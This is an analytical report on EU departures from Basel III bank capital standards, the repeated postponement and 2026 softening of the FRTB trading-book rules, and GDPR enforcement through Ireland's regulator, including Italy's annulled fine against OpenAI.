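EU law also multiplies the risk weight of loans to small and medium-sized firms by 0.7619. Take a portfolio of small loans worth €100 million in total, with a risk weight of 100% and the basic 8% requirement:

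€100 million × 100% × 0.7619 × 8% ≈ €6.1 million

Without the discount, the bank would need €8 million. The multiplier equals 8 divided by 10.5. Basel III added a 2.5% buffer to the 8% minimum, for a total of 10.5%, and the EU's discount cancels that buffer for loans to small firms by bringing the requirement back to almost exactly 8% of the loans' value.

The full discount applies only to the first €2.5 million that a firm owes, and a milder multiplier of 0.85 applies to the rest. On a single loan of €10 million, the capital requirement falls from €800,000 to about €662,000, a cut of 17% rather than 24%.

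The discount also raises the capital ratio that investors see, even though the bank's loans are no safer and it has raised no new capital. If the bank holds €8 million of capital against the €100 million portfolio, its ratio under the Basel text is 8%. Under EU law, the risk-weighted assets shrink to €76.2 million and the ratio rises to 10.5%.

The EU justifies the discount by arguing that small firms matter greatly for jobs and growth and have few sources of finance other than banks. In its reply to the 2014 assessment, *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission defended the EU's rules as a whole by stressing that they applied standards designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of the EU's banks. This is a weak defence of the discounts, because the Basel standards cover only internationally active banks. As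 Bruegel pointed out, the EU could therefore have reserved its concessions for small and medium-sized banks without breaching the standards.

The Committee objected that, where banks used their own models for credit risk, the treatment of small firms, other companies and governments departed materially from the text. It assesses whether weaker rules affect financial stability or give a country's banks an advantage over foreign competitors. It does not weigh the benefits to the local economy, and a country's reasons for departing from the text do not affect its grade. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different things. A government may reasonably decide that small firms need cheaper credit, but if it provides this by lowering capital requirements, the cost does not appear in any budget, and depositors and taxpayers bear part of the risk.

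### What survived in the 2025 law

The EU enacted its version of the final Basel III package in 2024, and most of it has applied since January 2025. The European Parliament (2024) promised to implement the remaining Basel standards faithfully, but also said that implementation should avoid a significant increase in overall capital requirements and take account of "specificities of the Union economy". These aims conflicted wherever the Basel text required more capital than legislators were willing to impose.

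The discount for small firms, the derivatives exemptions and a 25% discount on some infrastructure loans, which dates from 2020, all survived. The "Danish compromise", named after Denmark's 2012 presidency of the EU Council, also survived. Under the Basel text, a bank that owns an insurer must deduct the investment from its own capital, because the same money cannot cover losses in both businesses. EU supervisors may let the bank apply a risk weight to the investment instead. Deducting a €1 billion stake reduces the bank's capital by €1 billion. With a risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs only €80 million of capital for the same stake.

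The 2024 law added temporary concessions on the output floor, which limits how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure under standard risk weights. In 2025, large euro-area banks applied an average risk weight of 43% to corporate loans under their own models and 83% under the standard approach. At those averages, a bank whose only assets were €100 billion of such loans would report €43 billion of risk-weighted assets from its models. The floor would raise this to €60.2 billion (72.5% of €83 billion). Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use lower standard weights in this calculation for some mortgages and for companies without a credit rating. If that cut the standard figure from €83 billion to €65 billion, for instance, the floor would drop to €47.1 billion.

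Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy give the best estimate of the combined effect in *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*, an ECB staff paper that presents their own views. They used mid-2025 data on 113 large banks to project requirements in 2030, when the output floor will have its full effect.

| Departure from the Basel text | Reduction in required capital |
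|---|---|
| Insurance subsidiaries (Danish compromise) | €54 billion |
| Small-firm and infrastructure discounts, derivatives exemptions | €44.5 billion |
| Temporary concessions on the output floor | €24.9 billion |
| Total | €123.4 billion |

The total is about 10% of what the banks would otherwise have to hold. The largest item, the treatment of insurance subsidiaries, did not bring the EU its worst grade. It falls under the definition of capital, on which the Committee graded the draft EU rules materially non-compliant in a preliminary assessment in 2012 but raised the grade to largely compliant in 2014. Bruegel thought that EU negotiators had persuaded the assessors that the effect was smaller than it first seemed. Better data may also have helped, since the Committee acknowledged in 2012 that it had relied mainly on expert judgement because banks' figures were incomplete. Even so, €54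 billion makes the 2014 grade look generous, although banks' insurance holdings may have changed since then.

The Commission maintains that the EU has fully implemented Basel III except for FRTB, the trading-book rules, which it has postponed. Each remaining part of the package does now have a counterpart in EU law, but the law does not match the agreed text. Dzezulskis and colleagues list the departures in detail, and the consultancy Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* also describes several material deviations that generally lower capital requirements.

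Overall, Dzezulskis and colleagues judge EU requirements to be "largely in line with international standards". The EU also has some rules stricter than Basel's, which add about €42 billion, and supervisors set further requirements for individual banks, as the Basel framework expects them to. The researchers reject banks' complaint that the EU systematically goes beyond Basel. They also calculate that the largest EU banks would need more capital under the American rules in force at the end of 2025, while medium-sized ones would need less. That weakens the argument that Europe's biggest banks need concessions to compete with American rivals.

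The Basel Committee has not yet graded the new law. Its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) schedules publication of the EU and American results for the second quarter of 2029. The assessors will count any transitional relief that goes beyond the Basel text and is still in force on 1 January 2028, so the output floor concessions should count against the EU. But the handbook excludes the definition of capital from the new round because the Committee assessed it between 2012 and 2016. The assessors will therefore probably refer to the old findings on the Danish compromise rather than grade it again.

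### Did the grades change any rules?

The Basel Committee's assessments had their clearest success before it published its grade for the United States. The assessors found that US regulations left out many of Basel's minimum requirements for banks' own credit-risk models. The US agencies had put some of these requirements in examination manuals, but the manuals were generally not public and the assessors did not count them as binding. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before publication, the agencies proposed adding some of the missing requirements to the rules and promised to publish two of the manuals. The Committee extended its cut-off date to take this into account and graded the component largely compliant. The assessors wrote that they would have taken a harsher view without these steps.

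The agencies described the proposal partly as a clarification of existing standards, so it may have changed the grade more than it changed what banks had to do. It still made the requirements public and easier to enforce. The Committee would no longer give credit for a proposal alone, because the current handbook requires a country to finalise its amendments before the cut-off date.

The Committee also says that many other members amended their rules in response to assessors' findings. This is plausible, since a government that corrects a deviation during the review can keep it from lowering the grade. Grades therefore understate the programme's influence to some extent, though it is hard to say how much because some governments would have fixed the gaps anyway.

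However, the EU has kept both of its best-known departures for more than a decade since the 2014 assessment. After receiving its poor grade, it introduced the infrastructure discount and, later, the output floor concessions. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported Fitch's view that fixing all the major problems would require changes to the EU regulation. Only the Parliament and the member governments, which had written the exemptions, could make those changes. Leaders of the Parliament's main political groups responded to the grade by calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency".

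European supervisors were more sympathetic to the findings but had less power to act on them. The Commission could amend some of the CVA rules without new legislation, but not the article containing the exemptions. The EBA therefore proposed that supervisors monitor the exempted risk and consider extra requirements for banks where it was excessive. The EBA's *Competent authorities have made progress in their approaches to the supervision* (2025) reviewed how four national authorities handled trades with non-financial companies outside the EU, which are still exempt, and found that they were largely assessing the risk well enough. Such supervision makes the exemption less dangerous than the rule alone suggests, but it also means that treatment varies from bank to bank, which a common rule was supposed to prevent.

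The Basel Committee has done little to keep up the pressure. Its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists no new grade for EU or American capital rules since December 2014, only progress reports by the authorities themselves in 2016 and 2017. By 2029 the EU's bad grade will have gone over 14 years without an update, and a grade that old gives a government little reason to reopen a law.

Peer grading thus seems to work best on technical rules that officials can change themselves. The American agencies could rewrite their requirements for banks' models within months, but they could not repeal the Dodd-Frank ban on credit ratings. Officials can cite a grade when they ask their legislature to change a law, but the legislature faces no direct penalty for ignoring it. The next round of grading will be stricter, because any member without final rules on 1 January 2028 will receive a temporary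 grade of non-compliant. That deadline matters for the United States, whose latest proposal dates from 2026.

Bruegel argued in 2014 that the EU's departures would also reduce its influence over future standards, quoting a senior policymaker: "compliance is influence". Later events give this only limited support. When the Committee marked the United States down on securitisation, it was already revising that standard towards a method similar to the American one. The EU had also let banks permanently exclude some government bonds from their internal models, and so give them a risk weight of zero, although Basel expected banks to extend those models to nearly all their holdings. The final Basel III text of 2017 dropped that expectation.

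## Basel III delayed: the trading-book rules from 2016 to 2026

The EU has applied most of the final Basel III package since January 2025, with the concessions described above. It has not yet applied the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the part that sets how much capital banks must hold against losses on traded assets. The Basel Committee adopted FRTB in January 2016, but almost eleven years later the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States are still preparing to apply it.

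### What the trading-book rules are for

Banks keep their assets in two books. The banking book holds loans and other assets that a bank means to keep. The trading book holds shares, bonds and derivatives bought to resell or to hedge other trades, and its main danger is that market prices move against the bank. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks had too little capital to absorb trading-book losses, according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Basel Committee responded with stopgap rules, known as Basel 2.5, and then with the full review of the trading-book rules.

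Under the older rules, a bank that uses its own models calculates its value at risk, which is, put simply, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. Suppose a trading desk loses more than €20 million on only 10 days out of 1,000. Its value at risk is €20 million, whether it loses €25 million or €500 million on each of those 10 days. FRTB instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. For this desk, that average covers the worst 25 days, so a possible loss of €500 million raises the capital requirement.

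FRTB also sets a stricter boundary between the trading book and the banking book. Under the old rules, a bank could sometimes lower its capital requirement by moving an asset from one book to the other, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage within a single bank.

A bank can calculate its FRTB requirement with a standardised approach, which applies the regulator's weights to the bank's exposure to interest rates, share prices and so on. With its supervisor's permission, it can use internal models instead. Each trading desk then has to show that the gains and losses in its risk model stay close to those in the bank's pricing models. A desk that fails goes back to the standardised approach. If a bank using internal models cannot find enough verifiable market prices for something that affects its positions, such as the yield on a rarely traded bond, it must treat that risk as "non-modellable"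 and usually hold more capital for it.

### A start date that kept moving

| Decision | Start date |
|---|---|
| January 2016: Basel Committee adopts FRTB | 2019 |
| After a review that ended in January 2019 | 1 January 2022 |
| March 2020: postponement because of COVID-19 | 1 January 2023 |
| July 2024: EU law making FRTB binding takes effect | 1 January 2025 |
| July 2024: first EU postponement | 1 January 2026 |
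| June 2025: second EU postponement | 1 January 2027 |

Banks doubted the original 2019 date early on. IFLR's *Banks put FRTB on hold* quoted a banker who called it "obviously unworkable". It also reported that some banks had scaled back work they began before the Committee published the standards. After the Committee found technical problems with the rule, the governors and supervisors who oversee it asked it in December 2017 to review the calibration.

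The EU's own delays had more to do with other countries. The law that made FRTB binding took effect on 9 July 2024, and the Commission postponed its start fifteen days later, mainly because the United States had given no clear date. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that on 12 May 2025 the governors and supervisors unanimously reaffirmed that they expected everyone to implement Basel III in full and as soon as possible. The Commission postponed FRTB again one month later.

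The EU published the second delay on 19 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk* (2025). That was just over three months before the rules were due to start. The United Kingdom plans to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and internal models from 2028.

### What the United States proposed

In 2023 the American banking agencies proposed their version of the final Basel III rules, including FRTB. The Federal Reserve estimated that the proposal would raise capital requirements by 16% at the bank holding companies it covered. Banks campaigned hard against it. In 2024 the Fed put forward a softer version, which it expected to raise requirements by 9% at global systemically important banks (GSIBs), the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. Neither version became a final rule.

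On 19 March 2026 the agencies started again. In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Fed staff members Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects on the largest and most internationally active banks. Their figures are for common equity tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity.

| Change | Effect on required capital |
|---|---|
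| Basel III proposal | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for GSIBs | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

Press figures for the plan differ because each covers a different set of changes. The Basel III and surcharge proposals together reduce requirements by 2.4%, and the proposed stress-test changes double that reduction. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported a cut of close to 6%, or $60 billion, in tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure. That matches the staff's total including a leverage-ratio change that the Fed completed in November 2025.

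The Basel III part would raise capital requirements because higher charges for trading under FRTB slightly outweigh lower charges for lending. But the Fed also plans to assume smaller trading losses in its annual stress tests, which set another part of each bank's requirement. The staff expect this to offset the FRTB increase, leaving the total requirement for trading risk much the same.

The proposal also departs from the Basel text on trading. It gives banks more credit for diversification, on the reasoning that different positions seldom all lose money at once, and it makes internal models easier to use. It leaves out the output floor (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*). It also gives no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without one, risk teams would struggle to get money and staff for the work.

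Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the package as "unnecessary and unwise". He argued that the United States could adopt the Basel III reforms without materially weakening its capital rules.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese report of the same hearing, gave the end of the year as the target. The agencies had not issued a final rule by 6 December, but the Fed's board had scheduled a vote for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

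### Article 461a and the 2026 relief

Article 461a of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the Commission to monitor how other countries apply FRTB. If they deviate significantly, the Commission may postpone the EU's version by up to two years and may also soften it for up to three. The stated reason is that banks compete across borders in wholesale markets, so a client can easily move a trade to a bank with lighter rules.

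The Commission uses this power through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They have three months to object and can extend the period by another three, but they cannot amend the text.

By June 2026 the Commission had used up both years of postponement. On 4 June it adopted a third delegated act, which lets FRTB start on 1 January 2027 but softens it until 31 December 2029, the longest period Article 461a allows. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* presents the measures as a way to keep EU banks competitive while other major jurisdictions delay.

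Most of the act eases particular calculations:

- A trading desk may keep using its internal model even if the model's results differ too much from those of the bank's pricing models.
- Two verifiable prices during the observation period are enough to make a risk modellable.
- For governments whose debt carries a 0% risk weight, a bank's internal model may put the chance of default at zero.
- A bank that holds units in an investment fund needs to look at only half of the fund's assets by value, and only once a quarter.
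- Some complex options no longer attract an extra charge.

The act also multiplies the main component of the standardised approach by 0.9 and applies the same factor to the whole result of a simplified version for banks that trade little.

### How the multiplier works

The most powerful measure is an optional multiplier for banks whose requirements would rise under FRTB. Each bank calculates its own:

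*m* = *A* / *B*

where *A* is its market-risk requirement under the old rules and *B* is its requirement under FRTB after the other relief measures. It then multiplies *B* by *m*.

Take an invented bank that needs €1 billion under the old rules. Under the Basel version of FRTB it would need €1.42 billion, of which €1.2 billion comes from the component that gets the 0.9 factor. The factor takes off €120 million, so *B* is €1.3 billion. The multiplier is 1.0 / 1.3, or about 0.77, and

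€1.3 billion × 0.77 ≈ €1 billion

The bank ends up back at €1 billion, where it started. The 0.9 factor doesn't change that, because without it the multiplier would have been about 0.70 and the result would have been the same. The factor helps banks that don't use the multiplier, including those the act excludes from it because they use only the simplified approach.

Banks reset the multiplier every three months. If the old-rule requirement later rises to €1.1 billion and the FRTB requirement to €1.32 billion, the multiplier becomes 0.83 and the bank must hold €1.1 billion. Its requirement still responds to risk, but only as the old rules measure it. The bank must also calculate and report both sets of figures until it gives up the multiplier, which it cannot use again. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) adds that banks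 calibrate the multiplier after applying the output floor, so the floor should not bring back the increase.

A bank whose requirement is lower under FRTB than under the old rules does not need the multiplier and keeps the reduction. A bank that qualifies for the multiplier can therefore hold the smaller of the two requirements, and the total across banks can fall below what either set of rules would require. Suppose one bank needs €1 billion under the old rules and €1.3 billion under FRTB, while a second needs €1 billion under the old rules and €800 million under FRTB. Together they need €2 billion now and would need €2.1 billion under FRTB without the multiplier. With the multiplier, they would need €1.8 billion.

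The Commission describes the act as a set of temporary adjustments. AFME (2026), a trade association for large banks, welcomed it and called it a delay in the headline. For a bank that uses the multiplier, "delay" is more accurate, because the old rules will still determine its capital requirement for market risk until the end of 2029.

### Did Parliament or the Council object?

In August 2026 the EBA (2026) still described the act as under scrutiny. A full extension would have given Parliament and the Council until early December to object. By the autumn the trade press treated the relief as settled and wrote about what might replace it. This suggests, but does not prove, that neither body had objected.

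The EBA also had to deal with the boundary between the trading and banking books, because the multiplier uses the old boundary and FRTB introduces a new one. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (2026) reports that the EBA published a no-action letter on the subject on 3 August. In such a letter, the EBA advises national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing a provision. The effect resembles permissive enforcement, except that the EBA announces it and every supervisor gets the same advice.

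### The waiting game

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic say they want everyone to apply Basel III. Their delays could still make sense if each would rather wait than go first. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | United States adopts | United States waits |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts | EU 4, US 4 | EU 0, US 3 |
| EU waits | EU 3, US 0 | EU 2, US 2 |

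The EU and the United States both do best if they adopt the rules together, since their banks are then safer and compete on equal terms. Each does worst if it adopts alone. For example, if an EU bank must hold another €300 million in capital and its shareholders want a 10% return, it has to earn an extra €30 million a year from its clients, while its American rivals can keep their prices unchanged. So the EU does best to match the United States, whether that means adopting or waiting.

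What the EU does then depends on what it expects. If *p* is the probability that the United States adopts, adopting is better for the EU when

4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. With these payoffs, even a government that sincerely prefers joint adoption will wait if it thinks the chance of American adoption is only 60%. Economists call this an assurance game. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain by holding back even when the other was certain to adopt, and in which firm promises alone would not help.

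Waiting can also make adoption more expensive. The Commission noted that so few banks have adopted FRTB models that data vendors have done little to pool market prices. Each bank therefore has to treat more of its risks as non-modellable, which makes the models less attractive. Banks that prepared for a 2019 start also did much of that work too early.

Article 461a signals that the EU will wait if the United States does, so the United States cannot get the 3 points for holding back while the EU goes ahead. This should help only if American officials care what the EU does, and there is little sign that they do. Aiken and colleagues attribute the departures from Basel to American markets, accounting practices, law and policy objectives. The changes since 2023 seem to owe more to bank opposition and a new administration than to anything in Europe. If so, the EU's delays put little pressure on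 Washington, and the American timetable largely determines the European one.

Banks disagree about whether to delay the rules further. ISDA surveyed 31 EU and non-EU banks for the Commission's consultation, which closed in January 2026. According to Mondo Visione, 15 wanted more delay so that countries could start together, and 16 wanted to start in January 2027, partly because running two sets of rules side by side is complicated. Those wanting more delay held 57% of the group's risk-weighted assets for market risk, so on average they were the bigger traders. This is consistent with competitive pressure to delay, because bigger traders have the most to lose to foreign competitors.

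### The countries that went first

Canada and Japan had applied FRTB by mid-2024 without waiting for the United States, and Switzerland has since done the same. The simplest version of the game cannot explain this, but a version in which some countries lose less by adopting alone could. If adopting alone were worth 2.5 points to a country instead of 0, adopting would be its better choice whatever the United States did. Canada and Japan may be in this position if their banks depend less on competing with Wall Street for trading business.

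UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, trades around the world. *UBS takes standardised approach for FRTB* reported that the bank responded to the new trading-book rules (FRTB) by dropping its internal models for the standardised approach, and quoted sources who thought it might switch back. Canada's BMO also chose the standardised approach. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that both banks think their regulators may yet follow the softer American rules.

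The early adopters therefore show that a country can apply FRTB on its own, but not how much business its banks lose by doing so. A good test would compare the change in their banks' share of international trading after adoption with the change in American banks' share over the same period. If the early adopters' banks lost little, the Commission's case for the multiplier would be much weaker.

Adoption figures for the whole Basel Committee also show how far trading rules lag behind the rest. At the end of September 2025, members had put these parts of the final package into effect:

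| Part of Basel III | Share of the 27 member jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | about 80% |
| Credit valuation adjustment | nearly 70% |
| Market risk (FRTB) | nearly 40% |

The total of 27 appears to count the eight EU countries on the Committee separately. If it does, the EU's postponement accounts for about 30 percentage points of the gap, and FRTB would otherwise be roughly level with the rules on credit valuation adjustment.

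A newer figure looks better but is less informative. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported in March that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly. It gave no separate figure for market risk, and the members expected to implement "shortly" may include the EU, which had by then postponed FRTB twice. The governors and supervisors again called for full and consistent implementation, and ten days later the Fed approved its proposal for public comment.

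### Was the rule itself at fault?

FRTB was arguably not ready. Markets Media reported that ISDA warned early on that the test comparing risk models with pricing models could fail sound models, and pointed out that the standard described the test in two inconsistent ways. The Commission now accepts that several trading desks have had trouble passing even where their models may be sound. A newly issued bond has no 12-month price history, so a bank may have to treat it as non-modellable even if it trades actively. The extra charge for complex products depends on a contract's face value and mostly ignores hedges, so a bank that has removed nearly all the risk can still face the full charge.

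Banks' behaviour supports these complaints. FRTB was supposed to keep internal models central to the system, yet *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* reported that only four banks were known to be applying to use them. If banks find it too costly to calculate capital with the models they use to manage risk, supervisors lose some of the accuracy that the reform was meant to provide.

The flaws are a better reason to repair the rules than to apply the multiplier. The Basel Committee had already spent more than a year revising FRTB, and the 2026 act contains a specific remedy for each of the problems above. The multiplier cancels any remaining increase in capital requirements, even where the increase comes from a risk that the old rules underestimated. Delay itself also causes some of the problems, such as the shortage of pooled price data. Banks still calculate their requirements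 under stopgap rules from just after the financial crisis.

Temporary relief may not persuade banks to return to internal models either. A bank has little reason to spend years building and testing a model if the easier conditions expire at the end of 2029. Bautzer (2026) reported in October, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that the June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. Like the output floor concessions, the relief should also count against the EU in the Basel Committee's next round of grades.

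*European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission plans to make some changes to the trading-book rules permanent so that EU banks are not at a disadvantage to American ones. By early December, the Commission was likely to drop the discount on the standardised approach, apparently the 0.9 factor, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026). Dealers want a new allowance for diversification across asset types instead. The American proposal already gives more credit for diversification than Basel does, so if the dealers succeed, the EU and American rules will be closer to each other, but both will depart from the text agreed in 2019.

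## EU digital law: one rulebook, national enforcers

Governments have less room to delay or dilute the EU's data protection law than they had with the Basel standards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly, in the same words, in every member state since 25 May 2018. It is also a condition of market access, because it covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. A company that wants European customers must comply with the GDPR, but it can influence which country's authority enforces it. The GDPR is therefore the closest test of permissive enforcement in technology.

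### The one-stop-shop

When a company handles the data of people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is usually the office that makes the decisions about the data. This arrangement, called the one-stop-shop, spares the company from answering to 27 countries' authorities at once. It made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, among others.

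The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board's vote binds the lead authority, whereas no body can overrule a flag state in this way.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

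### Slow cases and low first offers

On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained that Google, Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. It could act alone because Google's Dublin office did not yet make the decisions about the data. Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data the day after the fine, under a plan it had announced the month before. Ireland's DPC announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints. The comparison is a little unfair to Ireland, because the DPC had to negotiate its draft decisions with other national authorities and the French authority did not.

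The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that by the end of that year it had concluded 61% of the 969 cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority. The campaigners counted draft decisions sent to other authorities, while the DPC counted complaints closed by any route, including amicable settlement. The campaigners' measure is the better guide to deterrence, because a settlement may satisfy one user without producing a ruling that other companies have to heed.

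The WhatsApp case shows how far the other authorities could shift a fine. The DPC opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether the messaging service, which belongs to Facebook (now Meta), told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it circulated a draft that proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, and the Board ruled on the dispute in July 2021. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million:

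€90 million + €30 million + €30 million + €75 million = €225 million

The €90 million was for breaching the GDPR's general principle of transparency, a breach the Board added to the case. The other three amounts, for breaches of specific duties to inform people, come to €135 million, so the fine would have been nearly three times the top of the Irish range even without the added breach. The Board had also told the DPC to count every breach towards the total, not just the gravest, and to take the turnover of the whole Facebook group into account. The total fine was still about 0.3% of Facebook's 2020 revenue of roughly $86 billion, compared with the GDPR's maximum of 4%.

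The Board pushed up other Irish fines too:

| Decision | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram advertising, January 2023 | €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook data transfers to the US, May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

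Helen Dixon, who ran the DPC until 2024, defended its record by arguing that decisions against companies with large legal budgets have to survive in court, and that careful inquiries take time. The DPC also pointed out that it had imposed two-thirds of all European data protection fines by value in 2022. That is a fair reply to the claim that Ireland does not enforce the law, though the Board had raised some of those fines. The DPC also sued the Board over an instruction to open new investigations into Meta's services, and the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

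The DPC's later decisions needed less correction. No other authority objected to its fines of €310 million against LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million against TikTok in 2025. By then its fines totaled around €4 billion. But companies have appealed most of the largest, and the DPC can collect a fine only after an Irish court confirms it.

### Why the companies were in Dublin

Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, a decade before the GDPR's one-stop-shop existed. Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5%, its workforce spoke English, and each arrival made it easier for the next company to hire. Lenient enforcement of the GDPR can't have attracted them, although an easygoing regulator under the older privacy law may have helped a little.

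Lenient enforcement could still have helped to keep the companies in Ireland. If it had been the main attraction, some of them should have moved their main establishment once the fines reached hundreds of millions of euros, and none of the biggest did. This is only moderate evidence, because leaving would also have meant giving up their tax arrangements and thousands of trained staff. Amazon's case also suggests that lenient enforcement wasn't the main attraction. Its European headquarters were in Luxembourg, another low-tax country, whose small authority fined it €746 million in 2021, then the largest GDPR fine.

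Google's 2019 change is closer to regulatory arbitrage, since it altered who was legally responsible for the data but barely changed the service. But a company could want to make such a change even if the Irish authority were strict, to qualify for the one-stop-shop.

### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to fix the delays with a new regulation on procedure. The Commission proposed it in July 2023 and the EU published it on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. The lead authority will have to share a summary of the key issues early, so that other authorities can object before it has spent years on a case. Complaints must end in a decision that is open to challenge.

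The lead authority must also send out its draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge, or within 27 months in exceptionally complex cases. The WhatsApp draft took about 24 months, so it would have missed the ordinary deadline but met the extended one.

The deadlines are fairly soft. *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a late step remains valid, and so does the final decision. Courts must consider delays when a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint, which gives a slow authority some reason to hurry. The new rules apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so inquiries under way by then can continue at the old pace.

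### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without an establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of a bug. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the bug had let some users see the titles of other users' conversations.

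| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | The bug exposes users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and orders changes |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of alleged violations |
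| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the decision |

The fine was the first under the GDPR over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not given users enough information, and had no system to check their ages. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum described these findings as hard to contest but questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million penalty for the facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

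The Garante knew that Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority in February 2024. It sent the Irish regulator the files on ongoing violations and kept those on violations it regarded as finished before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed over all the files. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. Other authorities with cases against OpenAI had transferred their files. The judge annulled the fine on this ground alone and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

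Lawyers disagree about whether any authority can now act on conduct from the launch period. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the DPC will take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the establishment, so the DPC may have no power over conduct that ended before the establishment existed, in which case nobody could punish that conduct.

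The Board's opinion counts somewhat against their reading, because the Board expects the new lead authority to continue the proceedings it inherits. But the opinion is guidance rather than law, and it mainly concerned ongoing violations. A single judge at first instance issued the ruling, and Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If each were preparing a €15 million fine (an invented figure), DeepSeek could put €180 million in doubt by setting up a recognised subsidiary in time. The subsidiary would have to be a real establishment, not just a registered address, but it would still cost little compared with the fines.

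It is less clear that OpenAI itself was trying to escape Italy. It set up the Irish company six days before the ban and had the usual commercial reasons to be in Dublin. By then the DPC had also imposed some of Europe's largest privacy fines. The recognition came 20 days after the Garante's formal accusations, but there is no evidence that OpenAI timed it that way. The ruling gives later companies a much clearer motive for such a move. ADVANT Nctm already describes the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as a "strategic lever" for managing risk.

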